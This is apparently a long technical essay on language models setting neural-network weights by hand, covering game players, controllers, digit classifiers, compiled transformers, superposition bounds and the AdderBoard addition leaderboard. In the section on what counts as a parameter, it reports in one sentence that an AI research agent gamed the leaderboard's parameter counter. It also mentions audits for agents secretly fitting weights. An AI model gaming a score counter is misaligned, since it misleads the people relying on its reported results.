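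The Turing Institute's team also checked whether Astra had remembered a Breakout network from its training data. They invented two variants of the game, one mirrored and one upside down, and asked Astra for networks for each. These networks averaged 515 on the versions they were written for. The network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0 on the variants, so Astra evidently worked from the source code it was given.

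Only 815 of the original Breakout network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 neurons in its first layer do anything. Two of the six track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will come down after bouncing off the walls. The network ignores the bricks. The second layer moves the paddle towards the predicted column. Its weights run from 200 to 1,000, so its neurons behave like on/off switches.

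Goworek and colleagues showed this by having Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra each translate the weights back into Python. The team let both models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both matched the network's average score of 502.9 over 1,000 games. A PPO network, in contrast, uses nearly all of its weights, and their median size is 0.08.

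An exact translation into a short program is strong evidence that the network was a program to begin with. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, had already concluded from the original post alone that Astra designed a program and then compiled it. He pointed out that the post lacked an obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code.

### Good programs before good weights

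The Turing Institute's team supplied that comparison. They gave several language models the same prompt but asked for a Python program instead of weights:

| Author | Game | Score of its program | Score of its networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Breakout | 580 | About 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asterix | 301 | About 15 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Breakout | 439 | 19 to 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Breakout | 129 | Below 5 |

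Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which date from July 2026, about one generation before Astra, could already work out how to play and write the strategy in code, but they couldn't turn it into weights. In every case the program did better than the network, and Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its own programs. Goworek and colleagues tested each Python program in only one run, so the exact scores are uncertain, but most of these gaps are too large to be noise.

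Writing a network's weights therefore takes two separate abilities, devising a strategy that can be stated as rules and encoding those rules as numbers. Since 2023, compilers such as Tracr have done the encoding mechanically for programs in their own restricted languages. Astra can encode an informal plan in a network whose shape someone else has fixed. Neither helps if no human or machine can devise the rules.

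The games also show that a specification can define the function to compute or, more weakly, only a way to score it. Breakout's source code defines the score, so anyone can measure how good a way of playing is, but it doesn't specify which move to make in a given position. Astra had to supply the function from positions to moves, which was easy because keeping the paddle under the ball is enough for a high score.

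### Go, steering and other rule-based tasks

Go is a harder case of the same kind. Its rules fit on a page and define the best move in any position as the one that leads to the best result if both sides then play perfectly. This definition can't be used as a practical program because nobody can search that far ahead. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) examines the boundary between games with and without a practical program. A language model wrote networks for ten games from the rules alone, and a separately written checker tested each network. The paper includes formal results on why the resources needed for an exact construction stay bounded for some games and grow with the number of positions for others.

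For Go on a small 9 × 9 board, Astra fell back on rules of thumb about liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones), groups one move from capture, and eyes (enclosed points that keep a group alive). It used Python code to help write the network's 1.5 million weights. According to Maier, the network won 54 to 55% of 2,000 games against each of two small PPO networks before Astra had seen it play. After 50 rounds of practice games and corrections, a network written the same way won 81 to 84%. Against a PPO network of the same size, the share of wins rose from 26–43% to 70–79%.

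Feedback on play made up for some of what the rules of thumb lacked, and it took far fewer games than the 20.5 million used to train the larger PPO network. But nobody tested the written network against an established Go program, and the original team produced only one network for each amount of practice. In Kundu (2026), *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Go network that won 85 to 94% of its games without practice, though against much weaker opponents.

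Kundu also had Claude write networks for standard control problems such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. On four of five problems, they beat networks trained with PPO for 100,000 steps, an early stage of training. Every network written or repaired for these problems implements a textbook controller. Several language models now seem able to write small controllers. Using *WeightBench*, a set of 42 tasks, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that the best models can write working control policies without ever running them.

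Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, tested such networks on a real tractor. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable each wrote a 253-parameter network to steer a research tractor along a path, starting from weights of zero and using at most 25 simulated test runs. A search by random variation, also starting from zero and with the same number of runs, found no working controller. Gradient descent reached higher accuracy but needed far more simulation. On the real tractor, the written controllers steered without intervention, and their errors were of the same order as those of a classic steering rule.

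Steering a tractor is physical and noisy, but the task can still be specified. Oksanen's prompts included the machine's equations, its limits and the meaning of every input, and there are already criteria in control theory for a good solution. In his survey of related work, he mentions a similar pattern in mathematics. Sato and colleagues had Claude write small networks to solve differential equations, and the networks were exact only where Claude built in a known formula for the solution.

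### Handwritten digits

There is no such theory for recognising handwritten digits. Most people can recognise a 9, but few could write a rule that covers the many ways of drawing one. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that classifies the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. As with Breakout, Astra had to answer in one reply, without tools or access to the images.

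| Classifier | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Written by Astra, average of three runs | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Network of the same shape, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Guessing would get about 10% right, so Astra turned a vague description of digits into weights that partly work. In each run, the first layer detects ink in particular regions, strokes and the insides of loops, and the second compares the results with several imagined variants of each digit. The networks recognised between 74 and 86% of the zeros and ones, but only 17 to 23% of the nines. Networks for digits turned on their side did equally well, so Astra had not simply remembered a classifier.

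The middle row of the table helps to locate the difficulty. The template classifier compares an image x with the average image m of each digit. If it picks the digit with the smallest squared distance, that is the same as picking the one with the largest value of

2m·x − m·m

because the remaining term, x·x, is the same for all ten digits. This is a single linear layer with 784 weights and one bias per digit, or 7,850 numbers in total. Anyone who has the ten average images can write those numbers down without gradient descent. Astra's network could have held them too, since it needs only ten of its 32 first-layer neurons for the ten scores. Encoding a classifier that gets 82% right is therefore easy, and what Astra lacked was the averages, which come from data.

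The comparison is a little unfair to Astra for the same reason. The template classifier had seen the training images and Astra had not. A fairer test of hand design would let the writer study examples or learn from its mistakes, but still forbid any fitting procedure. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes a test close to this. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote code to set all 5,994 weights of a digit classifier, and after each attempt it learned the accuracy and which digits the network had confused. Claude used hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning, and Toumbourou found similar techniques in Astra's Go network.

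Data alone doesn't provide a specification either, at least not one a person would recognise. The average images are easy to look at, but classifying with them gets 18% of the test digits wrong. The trained network gets most of those right, but nobody wrote down the rule it uses. The rise in accuracy from 82% to 97% is a fair measure of what training adds here beyond the most obvious description of the data.

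A result from neuroscience is more encouraging for hand-built perception. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model write image features by hand and used them to predict activity in the visual parts of the human brain. Over 600 attempts, the model arrived at 14 kinds of computation, including edge filters, colour contrast and the curvature of contours. On people and images from a different dataset, the predictions had a correlation of 0.443 with activity in the early visual areas, compared with 0.400 for the best of seven classical methods.

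These features resemble the artificial curve detectors and worked for a similar reason. Vision scientists had already described many of the computations. A statistical fit to recorded brain activity determined how much each of the 9,996 features counts, so the hand-written part did not produce the final answer by itself.

### Thirteen algorithms and four language tasks

The same study offers the clearest comparison between tasks that have a program and tasks that don't. Mehta and colleagues gave Claude models 17 tasks and a small transformer with empty weights. Thirteen tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting, multiplication and putting dates into a standard format. The other four involved language: sorting questions into six types, judging whether a film review is positive, detecting paraphrases, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude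 had to set the weights in code, without any training. After each attempt it received the transformer's accuracy on 200 visible examples, and it made about 39 attempts per run.

On the algorithmic tasks, all 26 networks by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 2,000 new examples. Most implement an algorithm from a textbook. For the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the network repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). This never changes the greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference. For 12 and 18:

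(12, 18) → (6, 12) → (6, 6) → (0, 6) → (6, 0)

The first entry is the answer. Three ReLU neurons are enough for each step. Two compute a = max(0, A − B) and b = max(0, B − A), and the third carries B forward. Then |A − B| is a + b, and min(A, B) is B − b.

The network repeats this step 1,000 times, exactly as many as the pair 999 and 1 needs. For 1,500 and 1, it would stop at (500, 1) and give the wrong answer. This isn't an error, since the task covers only numbers of up to three digits, but it shows that even an algorithmic specification has to include the range of inputs. Mehta and colleagues warn that a perfect score on their tests doesn't guarantee a correct answer on every input.

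Language went differently. The written networks did well above the level of always choosing the most common answer on three of the four tasks. On paraphrases they did worse than that. They were also much larger:

| | 13 algorithmic tasks | 4 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new examples (Opus 5.5) | 100% in all runs | Clearly above the simple baseline on three, below it on paraphrases |
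| Typical size late in the search | About 200 parameters | About 190,000 parameters |
| What the weights contain | Mostly known algorithms | Word patterns and simple rules |

The sizes of the networks reflect the tasks as well as the designs. Once a network for an algorithmic task was correct, Opus spent most of its remaining attempts shrinking it, and the smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. They could be this small because the functions had short descriptions. The weaker models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reached nearly the same accuracy with medians of 41,600 and 100,000 parameters. Nobody found a short description for the language tasks, and the networks for them stayed large.

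Since the agents wrote their own code, they could have cheated by fitting the weights in secret. A separate model audited every saved network and its logs for training and other violations, and the researchers excluded the few that failed. They also reran the code that writes the weights on altered task data. The weights didn't change, which rules out direct fitting to those data. The labels still influenced the weights indirectly, because the agents kept the rules that raised their scores on the visible examples, but this influence is much weaker than training on every example.

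Another check was whether a network could be rebuilt from a description of at most 200 words. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the descriptions, and a fresh session of Opus rebuilt the networks from them. The rebuilt algorithmic networks were all fully accurate and had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals. The rebuilt language networks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. A 200-word text can't contain thousands of word patterns, so the new session must have supplied most of them from what Opus already knew. The test therefore shows that the plan is easy to state, but not that the description specifies the whole network.

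### What a written language model contains

The best network for film reviews uses such a list. Attention heads first gather the neighbouring words at each position. Then 1,515 neurons each detect one hand-written word pattern, which counts as evidence for or against the film. Another attention layer reverses any positive evidence that follows a word such as "not". The last layer adds up the evidence. In "not a good film", "good" counts in favour, "not" reverses it, and the result is negative.

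The rule for "not" captures a little real structure, since one mechanism works for every positive pattern. But it is crude, and would reverse the praise in "not only good but moving" unless a separate pattern covered the phrase. The designer has to add an exception wherever the rule fails, and that exception may need further exceptions.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a study of written networks for new games, rebuilt 21 of the 24 released language-task networks and found that 99% of their parameters were exactly zero. Nearly all the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Internally, the networks therefore resemble Astra's Breakout player, even though there was no good program for their tasks.

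A transformer is perhaps the wrong place for such a list. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) let language models choose their own structure for ARC, a test of four-option school science questions. The models saw ten questions with answers. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all chose a large table of facts with a fixed lookup procedure and no attention or MLPs.

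Claude wrote 4,288 facts as plain sentences, and a script turned each one into a row of the table. The row records which concepts the sentence mentions, where "bird", "birds" and "bird's" count as one concept. To score an answer, the network looks for a row that matches both the question and the answer. In its simplest form, the score of option c is

s_c = max_i (k_i · q)(k_i · o_c)

where k_i is row i, q holds the concepts in the question, and o_c holds the concepts that appear in the option but not in the question.

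For example, one option for the question "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?" is "hollow bones". Claude had written a row with the fact "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". If every concept counts as 1, this row shares two concepts with the question ("bird" and "fly") and two with the option ("hollow" and "bones"), so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. For the option "larger feet", a row that mentions birds and feet but not flying scores only 1 × 1 = 1. The actual table gives rarer concepts more weight, and the best row for "hollow bones" scores 70, compared with 13 to 22 for the other options.

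| Model | ARC questions with answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 25% |
| Two-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3,358 | 29.8% |
| Two-layer transformer, written by Claude | 10 | 36.1% |
| Fact table, Claude's first version | 10 | 50.8% |
| Fact table, Claude's fifth version | 10 | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained on text and then trained on ARC | 3,358 | 82.1% |

Ok and Lee also designed a faster table that looks up pairs of concepts. Claude's versions scored between 49.6% and 52.4%. When Claude put the facts into the transformer instead, the transformer did worse than an ordinary keyword search through the same sentences. Dense keys overlap, so each fact interferes with the others, as features do in superposition.

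The comparison with a transformer trained from scratch is weak evidence about training in general, because about 3,000 questions are far too few to teach a network what birds and bones are. Qwen had learned that from a huge amount of text before it saw any ARC questions. Claude had also learned it from text, and could write some of it into the table.

### Specifications or lists of rules

In one sense, the table and the review classifier meet the specification condition, because each network correctly computes a function that somebody wrote down in full. But users wanted to know which answer is right or whether the reviewer liked the film, and the written function is only a stand-in for that. If the ten-number sorter returns a wrong order, somebody made a mistake in the program or the weights, whereas the fact table gets nearly half of the questions wrong even though every row works as its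 author intended.

The number of cases each rule covers helps distinguish tasks that have a program to write down from tasks that don't. The seven rules of the ALTA parity program cover every bit string of any length, while the rows of the fact table mostly cover one question each. When Ok and Lee removed single lines at random from Claude's tables, between 0.5 and 1.8 of the 3,530 test answers changed on average. Accuracy fell only from 50.8% to 49.1% when the network used just the best-matching fact for each option, so it rarely needs to combine facts.

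This makes the table easy to maintain but slow to improve. Unlike in a trained network, a wrong answer can be traced to a particular row, and correcting that row changes almost nothing else. Between the first version and the fifth, the table grew from 0.94 to 3.35 million parameters, and accuracy rose by 3.6 points. These figures give no reason to expect that more rows would soon close the gap of almost 28 points to Qwen.

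Much of what people know about language is arguably also a list, since nobody can derive the meaning of "bones" from a principle. For some tasks, a list is even the correct specification. A component that flags a fixed set of product names, or sorts incoming letters into a company's own categories, should do what the list says and nothing more, so written weights could meet the specification condition there. But in paraphrase, translation and open conversation, the number of cases has no useful limit, and people agree about most of them without being able to say why.

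Some tasks may have more structure than anyone has yet written down. The rule for "not" already covers many cases, and a better grammar of negation would cover more. So the results for language are only a lower bound on what hand-written rules can do, especially since they come from first attempts made within a few weeks of the original post.

### When the designer is a language model

It is debatable whether any of the networks written since November 2026 count as human design. People supplied the tasks, source code, network shapes and tests, but a language model chose the weights. Oksanen describes this division of labour openly. The engineer states what the machine must do, passes on the relevant theory and checks the result, but may not know what any individual number in the network means.

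The specification condition still largely applies, because somebody has to say what the component should compute. Astra did well where the source code of a game or a known theory supplied most of that specification. In the language tasks, the model also supplied content, including 4,288 science facts and 1,515 word patterns, but it had been trained on human writing by gradient descent. Training is therefore still the indirect source of that knowledge, and the written weights hold only the small part of it that the model could put into explicit rules.

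The methods also seem to be human. Kundu's controllers are textbook ones, and Toumbourou's classifier uses features from before deep learning. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford whom the Hindustan Times quoted as an outside expert, thought it likely that Astra's abilities emerged only because it had been trained on earlier experiments led by people. If so, the networks are indirect evidence that people know how to design such components, and the language model mainly contributes persistence and speed. Takehi and colleagues, however, describe the results as well beyond what they would expect from humans. That comparison is hard to judge because, as Goworek and colleagues remark, few people have tried to do this by hand.

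Whether people understand the finished networks is a separate question. Astra described its plan for Breakout when it wrote the weights, and the two independent translations into Python agreed with that description. A person can read the Python, but in most of these studies language models did the reading, auditing and rebuilding, and Astra's full reasoning remains hidden. A person who wanted to vouch for the Go network's 1.5 million weights would have to check the code that generated them, much as programmers check source code and trust the compiler to translate it.

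## Why compiled models are large for what they do

A function with a short description can still compile to a large network. The plan for sorting ten numbers has three steps, but the compiled sorter uses 222 dimensions. When Claude Opus 5.5 set weights for its 13 algorithmic tasks, half of its smallest accurate networks had 166 parameters or fewer. Compiled models are therefore larger than they have to be. For the economy condition, it matters whether the compiler or setting weights by hand causes the extra size.

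### Where the width goes

Tracr's one-hot blocks add one dimension to the residual stream for every value of every categorical variable. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of up to 1,000 positions, which are roughly the sizes in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The two input blocks need

50,000 + 1,000 = 51,000

dimensions before the program has computed anything. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 dimensions for everything.

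In the MLPs, the sizes multiply, because the lookup tables in *Tracr* use one hidden unit for every pair of values. An operation on a token and its position therefore takes

50,000 × 1,000 = 50,000,000

hidden units, compared with 3,072 in each MLP of the smallest GPT-2. The first weight matrix alone has 2.55 trillion entries, about 20,000 times as many numbers as that entire model. Nearly all of them are zero, because each unit needs only one token entry and one position entry.

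Some of this cost is unavoidable. A function that gives an arbitrary yes or no for each of the 50 million pairs contains 50 million bits of information, and the weights have to hold them. But they don't need 50 million hidden units to do it. One unit per position is enough. Unit j gets a weight of 1 from position j and a bias of −1. Its weight from each token is 1 if the answer for that token at position j is yes, and 0 if it is no. If f(a, b) is the answer for token a at position b, the units compute:

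```
unit b:             f(a, b) + 1 − 1 = f(a, b)
any other unit j:   f(a, j) + 0 − 1 ≤ 0, which ReLU turns into 0
```

The answer is the sum of the 1,000 units. The first matrix shrinks by a factor of 50,000, to 51 million entries, without any training.

The 51,000 dimensions aren't necessary either. In the binary code that Giannou's looped computer uses for addresses, a token's number fits into 16 dimensions and a position's into ten, and a head can still test whether two tokens are equal. But no single dimension identifies a token, so a lookup has to decode the token's number first.

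Tracr also never reuses space, because it reserves each variable's dimensions throughout the network. Twenty intermediate variables with 1,000 values each take 20,000 dimensions, although 3,000 would be enough if the program never needed more than three of the variables at once. Ordinary compilers reuse a processor's registers once the values in them are no longer needed. ALTA's parity program reuses dimensions too, but it needs extra rules to erase old values. ALTA also saves space by using lists of rules in place of Tracr's tables, but only if many combinations of values share a rule or need none.

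### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner's team tried to remove some of the waste after compilation with gradient descent. To a compiled model whose stream has D dimensions, they added a D × d matrix W, with d smaller than D. Whenever a layer writes to the stream, W compresses its output to d dimensions. Whenever a layer reads from the stream, the transpose of W expands the vector back to D dimensions. The team froze all the compiled weights and trained only W. As in the toy models of superposition, two variables interfere unless their rows of W are perpendicular.

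The loss has two parts, which *Tracr* weights equally and averages over inputs:

loss = L_out + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

L_out measures the error of the final answer, using squared error for numerical outputs and cross-entropy for categorical ones. The sum compares the output of each layer i in the compiled model, hᵢ, with the corresponding output in the compressed model, ĥᵢ. Its purpose is to make the compressed model follow the same steps as the compiled one.

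For `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the share of "x" so far, six dimensions worked practically as well as the original 14, but performance got worse with fewer than six. In a version with eight dimensions, the variables that the program uses (the input "x", `is_x` and the result) mostly had separate dimensions. The entries for other letters had disappeared, since the program depends only on whether a token is "x". The position entries overlapped, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time. The input "x" and `is_x` also shared some space, presumably because they carry almost the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not separate the useful variables from the useless ones like this.

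The compressed `sort_unique` model kept its accuracy but apparently switched to a more compact encoding of each token's target place, even though training penalized departures from the compiler's steps. The cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and those of the compiled model stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. Lindner and his co-authors call this a setback for adding compression to Tracr, because the compiler's labels would no longer describe the model correctly.

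The method also shrinks only the residual stream. The MLP weights are frozen, so the hidden layers keep their width, and all 50 million hidden units would remain in the example with 50,000 tokens.

### Computing with overlapping features

Designers can also put features into superposition on purpose. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how an MLP can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. The main task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, like the neuron for "the cat", and needs 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

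Their alternative lets pairs share neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it is positive whenever at least two features in its subset are active. To find out whether A and B are both active, a later layer averages all the neurons that read both. Suppose there are four of these, and one of them also reads C:

| Active features | The four neurons | Average | Correct answer |
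|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

The errors in the last two rows are the interference. Averaging over more neurons reduces it, but halving the permitted error ε takes about four times as many neurons.

With one-hot inputs, the number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of m, but that power is large: the proof uses a width of order (log m)⁸/ε². For 1,000 features, with natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, (log m)⁸ is about 5 million, ten times as many neurons as the obvious solution needs. The construction saves neurons only with far more features, though a less cautious one might do better. If the inputs overlap, one of the paper's theorems gives a width of roughly √m for a fixed error, while its abstract gives m^(2/3).

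Hänni and colleagues also proved that, in a wide enough MLP with random weights, a suitable weighted sum of the neurons recovers each of the pairwise ANDs. So this kind of efficiency doesn't depend on training. Interference would still build up over many layers, so they added error-correcting layers to stop it. With these, a network of width d can imitate a logic circuit of width about d^1.5. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could imitate a circuit with a million gates per layer.

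Adler and Shavit (2024) derived a limit on such savings by counting, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a network's weights can be set to put 1,000 features in any chosen order. Each of the 1000! possible orders needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,529 bits. At 16 bits per weight, that takes at least 534 weights, slightly more than a 23 × 23 matrix has. A one-hot design would use a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

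In general, the bound for computing m features is of order m log m bits, or about √(m log m) neurons if each weight has a fixed number of bits. The bound holds even if the network may make some mistakes, and it also covers pairwise ANDs when the weights determine which pairs to compute. The layer by Hänni and colleagues can have fewer neurons because it always computes every pair, so its weights don't have to store which pairs to compute. Any weights that later pick out particular pairs have to store that information instead.

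Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to their bound. These networks use on the order of √m · log m neurons and a constant number of layers, and they make no errors, but they rely on very few features being active at once. If up to v features are active, the networks must be larger by a factor of order v2^v · log m. The v2^v part is 8 for two active features and 10,240 for ten.

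With superposition, n neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n, but they can compute at most about n²/log n features. A designer can save a lot of storage by packing 51,000 one-hot dimensions into a few hundred overlapping ones, but the layers that compute with those features can't shrink nearly as far. This limit on computation also applies to trained networks.

### Facts without a formula

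Some functions have no structure that a designer can exploit. Nothing about the word "France" implies "Paris", so a network has to store the pair. Specifying an arbitrary assignment of 200 possible capitals to 200 countries takes about 1,529 bits (200 × log₂ 200), which would fit in 96 numbers of 16 bits each. A one-hot lookup MLP for the same facts has two matrices with 40,000 entries each.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, built much smaller MLPs for this purpose by explicit construction. By their definition, an MLP stores a fact if its output for the key "France" has a larger dot product with the embedding of "Paris" than with the embedding of any other value. The output doesn't need to equal the embedding of "Paris", and making them equal can even select the wrong value. Suppose two values have the embeddings 1 and 2.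 An output of 1 gives dot products of 1 and 2, which selects the second value. An output of −1 gives −1 and −2, which selects the first.

This freedom allows a two-part design, in which an encoder maps each key to a short code and a linear decoder expands the code into an output that selects the right value. Dugan and colleagues found that their MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than those of an earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues. The required size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as in MLPs trained by gradient descent. Even with the same growth rate, a constructed MLP may still be several times larger than a trained one.

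The number of parameters needed to store a set of facts depends on the embeddings of the values. Dugan's team defined a measure of how easily a dot product can separate these embeddings, and it predicted the size of both constructed and trained MLPs with an R² above 0.97. When the embeddings were badly spread, rescaling them to even them out shrank constructed MLPs by a factor of up to 32. The team also found that the more facts an MLP of a given size holds, the harder it is for the rest of a transformer to use them.

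*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes a later construction with the best possible storage capacity and proven safety margins for arbitrary embeddings. Its analysis covers only single-layer transformers, but there is now little reason to think that hand-set weights must be much less efficient than trained ones at storing facts.

### Adding ten-digit numbers

Addition is a more striking counterexample to the idea that hand-set networks are large. In early 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of the looped-transformer paper, asked two AI coding systems to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers. Codex's model had 1,644 parameters and Claude Code's had 6,080. He then started AdderBoard, a public leaderboard for the task with separate lists for trained and hand-coded networks. An entry must use self-attention, generate the answer digit by digit, and get at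 least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The surrounding code must not do any of the addition.

| Date in 2026 | Smallest hand-set network | Smallest trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | 36 parameters | 311 parameters |
| Mid-April, on the leaderboard | 10 | 62 |
| Smallest reported elsewhere | 5 (October) | 57 (March) |

The 57-parameter network comes from *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026), whose second author is Anthropic's language model. The five-parameter network comes from *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper about an AI research agent. The agent designed it from the rules alone in a run that took eight minutes and cost $1.05. The network passed all 10,010 of the leaderboard's test sums.

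If the network received each number as a single value, two weights of 1 would be enough. The difficulty is that it receives digits. It must pair up the right ones and pass carries along. Several hand-coded entries, including a 66-parameter network by a user called cosminscn, pair the digits using a position code that goes round a circle every 11 tokens, and so does the five-parameter network. Such a network can work like this, with the lowest digit of each number first:

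1. Each number and the separator after it take up 11 tokens, so matching digits of the two numbers are at the same point on the circle. A head that attends to this point gives both digits a weight of ½ and fetches half their sum.
2. A second head supplies the previous pair, x and y. The network compares their sum with z, the digit it has just written. If the pair produced no carry, x + y − z is 0 or −1. If it did, the difference is 9 or 10. A single threshold between 0 and 9 therefore recovers the carry.
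3. The network adds the carry to the current sum and subtracts 10 if the total is 10 or more.
4. To turn the result t into a token, it gives each digit j the score 2tj − j², which is highest at j = t. Percepta's memory lookup uses the same parabola.

For 57 + 68:

| Current pair | Previous sum minus digit written | Carry | Total | New digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 = 15 | – | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 + 6 = 11 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
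| 0 + 0 = 0 | 11 − 2 = 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reading the new digits from the bottom up gives 125. The network never stores the carry, because it can always compute it from the digits already written.

The saving comes from treating digits as numbers, so that one addition covers all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. A network that treats digits as just ten different labels must encode the result for each combination. ALTA's addition program works on labels and has 884 hidden units, while the ten-parameter entry on AdderBoard has two. The comparison slightly favors AdderBoard, because ALTA's program also handles numbers of other lengths and was tested with up to 50 digits.

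Training can discover the same trick. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to an earlier version of Zarechnev and Claude's network, shows the ten digits on an arc, with one coordinate rising from 0 to 9. A head averages two digits with nearly equal weights, so this coordinate encodes their sum, and the MLP detects whether the sum has reached 10. Zarechnev and Claude also saved 11 parameters in their trained network by producing queries and keys from one shared matrix, a method they borrowed from a hand-coded entry.

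### What counts as a parameter

Five parameters are fewer than most people would need to describe the method, so much of the information must be somewhere else. AdderBoard counts a shared parameter only once, however many places in the network use it, and doesn't count fixed position codes at all. The previous-token head from the beginning shows how much depends on such rules:

| Counting rule | Parameters in the head |
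|---|---|
| Every matrix entry | 120 |
| Nonzero entries | 11 |
| Distinct nonzero values | 2 |
| Distinct values, with direct copies free | 1 |

People who compete on AdderBoard have used several of these rules. One version of *TinyAdder*, the hand-coded network that held the record in February, has 95 parameters when all nonzero weights are counted. Another has 36, because direct copies are not counted and a value the network sends to many places is counted only once. A nine-parameter version also generates some of its weights with a function that counts upwards, which is described in its notes as "pushing the rules".

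Trained entries benefit as well. In Zarechnev and Claude's network, the same matrix of ten numbers prepares the values for attention, forms the second half of the MLP and converts the final vector into scores for the digits. Another ten numbers don't count toward the total because the authors fixed them before training.

Counting shared weights once is reasonable, since a file needs to store them only once, but it leaves out the information in the pattern of sharing. A designer who notices that two weights could have the same value can write this into the network's code without adding to the count. A standard transformer has to learn such weights as separate numbers. The count also leaves out precision. *TinyAdder* lowers an attention score by the natural logarithm of 10 for each step back, which divides the attention weight by ten, so a head can read a row of digits as one number. Ten-digit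 numbers take up to 34 binary digits, more than the 24 that FP32 keeps, so the network runs in FP64.

There is a similar dispute over what counts as a transformer. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu guessed that a recurrent network could do the task with fewer than ten parameters, using one neuron for the digit and another for the carry, but thought this might be too much "cheating". The score can also be abused outright, as when the *Infinity Machine* agent gamed the parameter counter in the session after the one that produced the five-parameter network.

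Counting every matrix entry, with no parameter sharing, narrows the gap between hand-set and trained networks but probably doesn't reverse it. The ten-parameter hand-set network has a two-dimensional residual stream, one head and two hidden units, so its matrices would have about 50 entries, including an embedding for the ten digits. The 62-parameter trained network would have about 100. The hand-set network's advantage therefore falls from sixfold to roughly twofold. Zarechnev and Claude put their own network's overhead at 1.43 times, but they compared it with a hand-coded network of 40 parameters, and much smaller hand-coded networks have been built since.

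### Waste from compiling and waste from designing

Most of the waste in Tracr's models comes from compiling arbitrary programs by one general method. Tracr can't recognise addition, so its table for adding two variables is as large as a table of random answers. For the same reason, it can't assume that some distinctions won't matter and pack variables together, so it has to keep every value separate. A better compiler could recognise common operations, reuse dimensions and choose shorter codes without training. AdderBoard shows how much smaller compiled models could be, at least for arithmetic.

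Hand-designed networks can also be larger because their designers want to prove that they work. Hänni and colleagues require every feature to be readable with a small error on every allowed input, while training minimises the average error. A trained network can therefore let two features interfere with each other if they rarely occur together, but a designer who wants a guarantee must leave room for the worst case. AdderBoard entries don't need such a guarantee and only have to pass a test on about 10,000 of the 10²⁰ possible sums, although designers could prove many of the entries correct.

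Finding the shortcuts also takes work that a compiler avoids. Many contributors spent several weeks reducing the hand-coded record from 36 parameters to ten, and most of their tricks apply only to addition. The eight-minute design from *Infinity Machine* suggests that AI systems can do this work quickly when the task is simple and easy to check. But such shortcuts would do little to shrink the written language networks, which are large because their lists of word patterns are long.

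Compactness also makes a network harder to modify. A programmer can change one variable in a Tracr model without affecting the others, because each has its own dimensions. In Zarechnev and Claude's adder, adjusting the shared matrix to improve the output also changes what the attention head fetches and what the MLP writes.

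## Why hand-set weights break under noise, rounding and further training

Proofs about hand-set networks usually assume exact arithmetic, a known maximum input length and fixed weights. But hardware rounds numbers, inputs get longer, and people train the networks further. A designer can calculate many of the resulting errors in attention heads in advance.

### How much attention leaks

Suppose a head should read a single position, and each of the n other positions scores at least b lower. Softmax then gives each competitor at most e^(−b) times the winner's weight, which is itself at most 1. The share of attention that leaks to the wrong positions is therefore limited:

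leak ≤ n · e^(−b)

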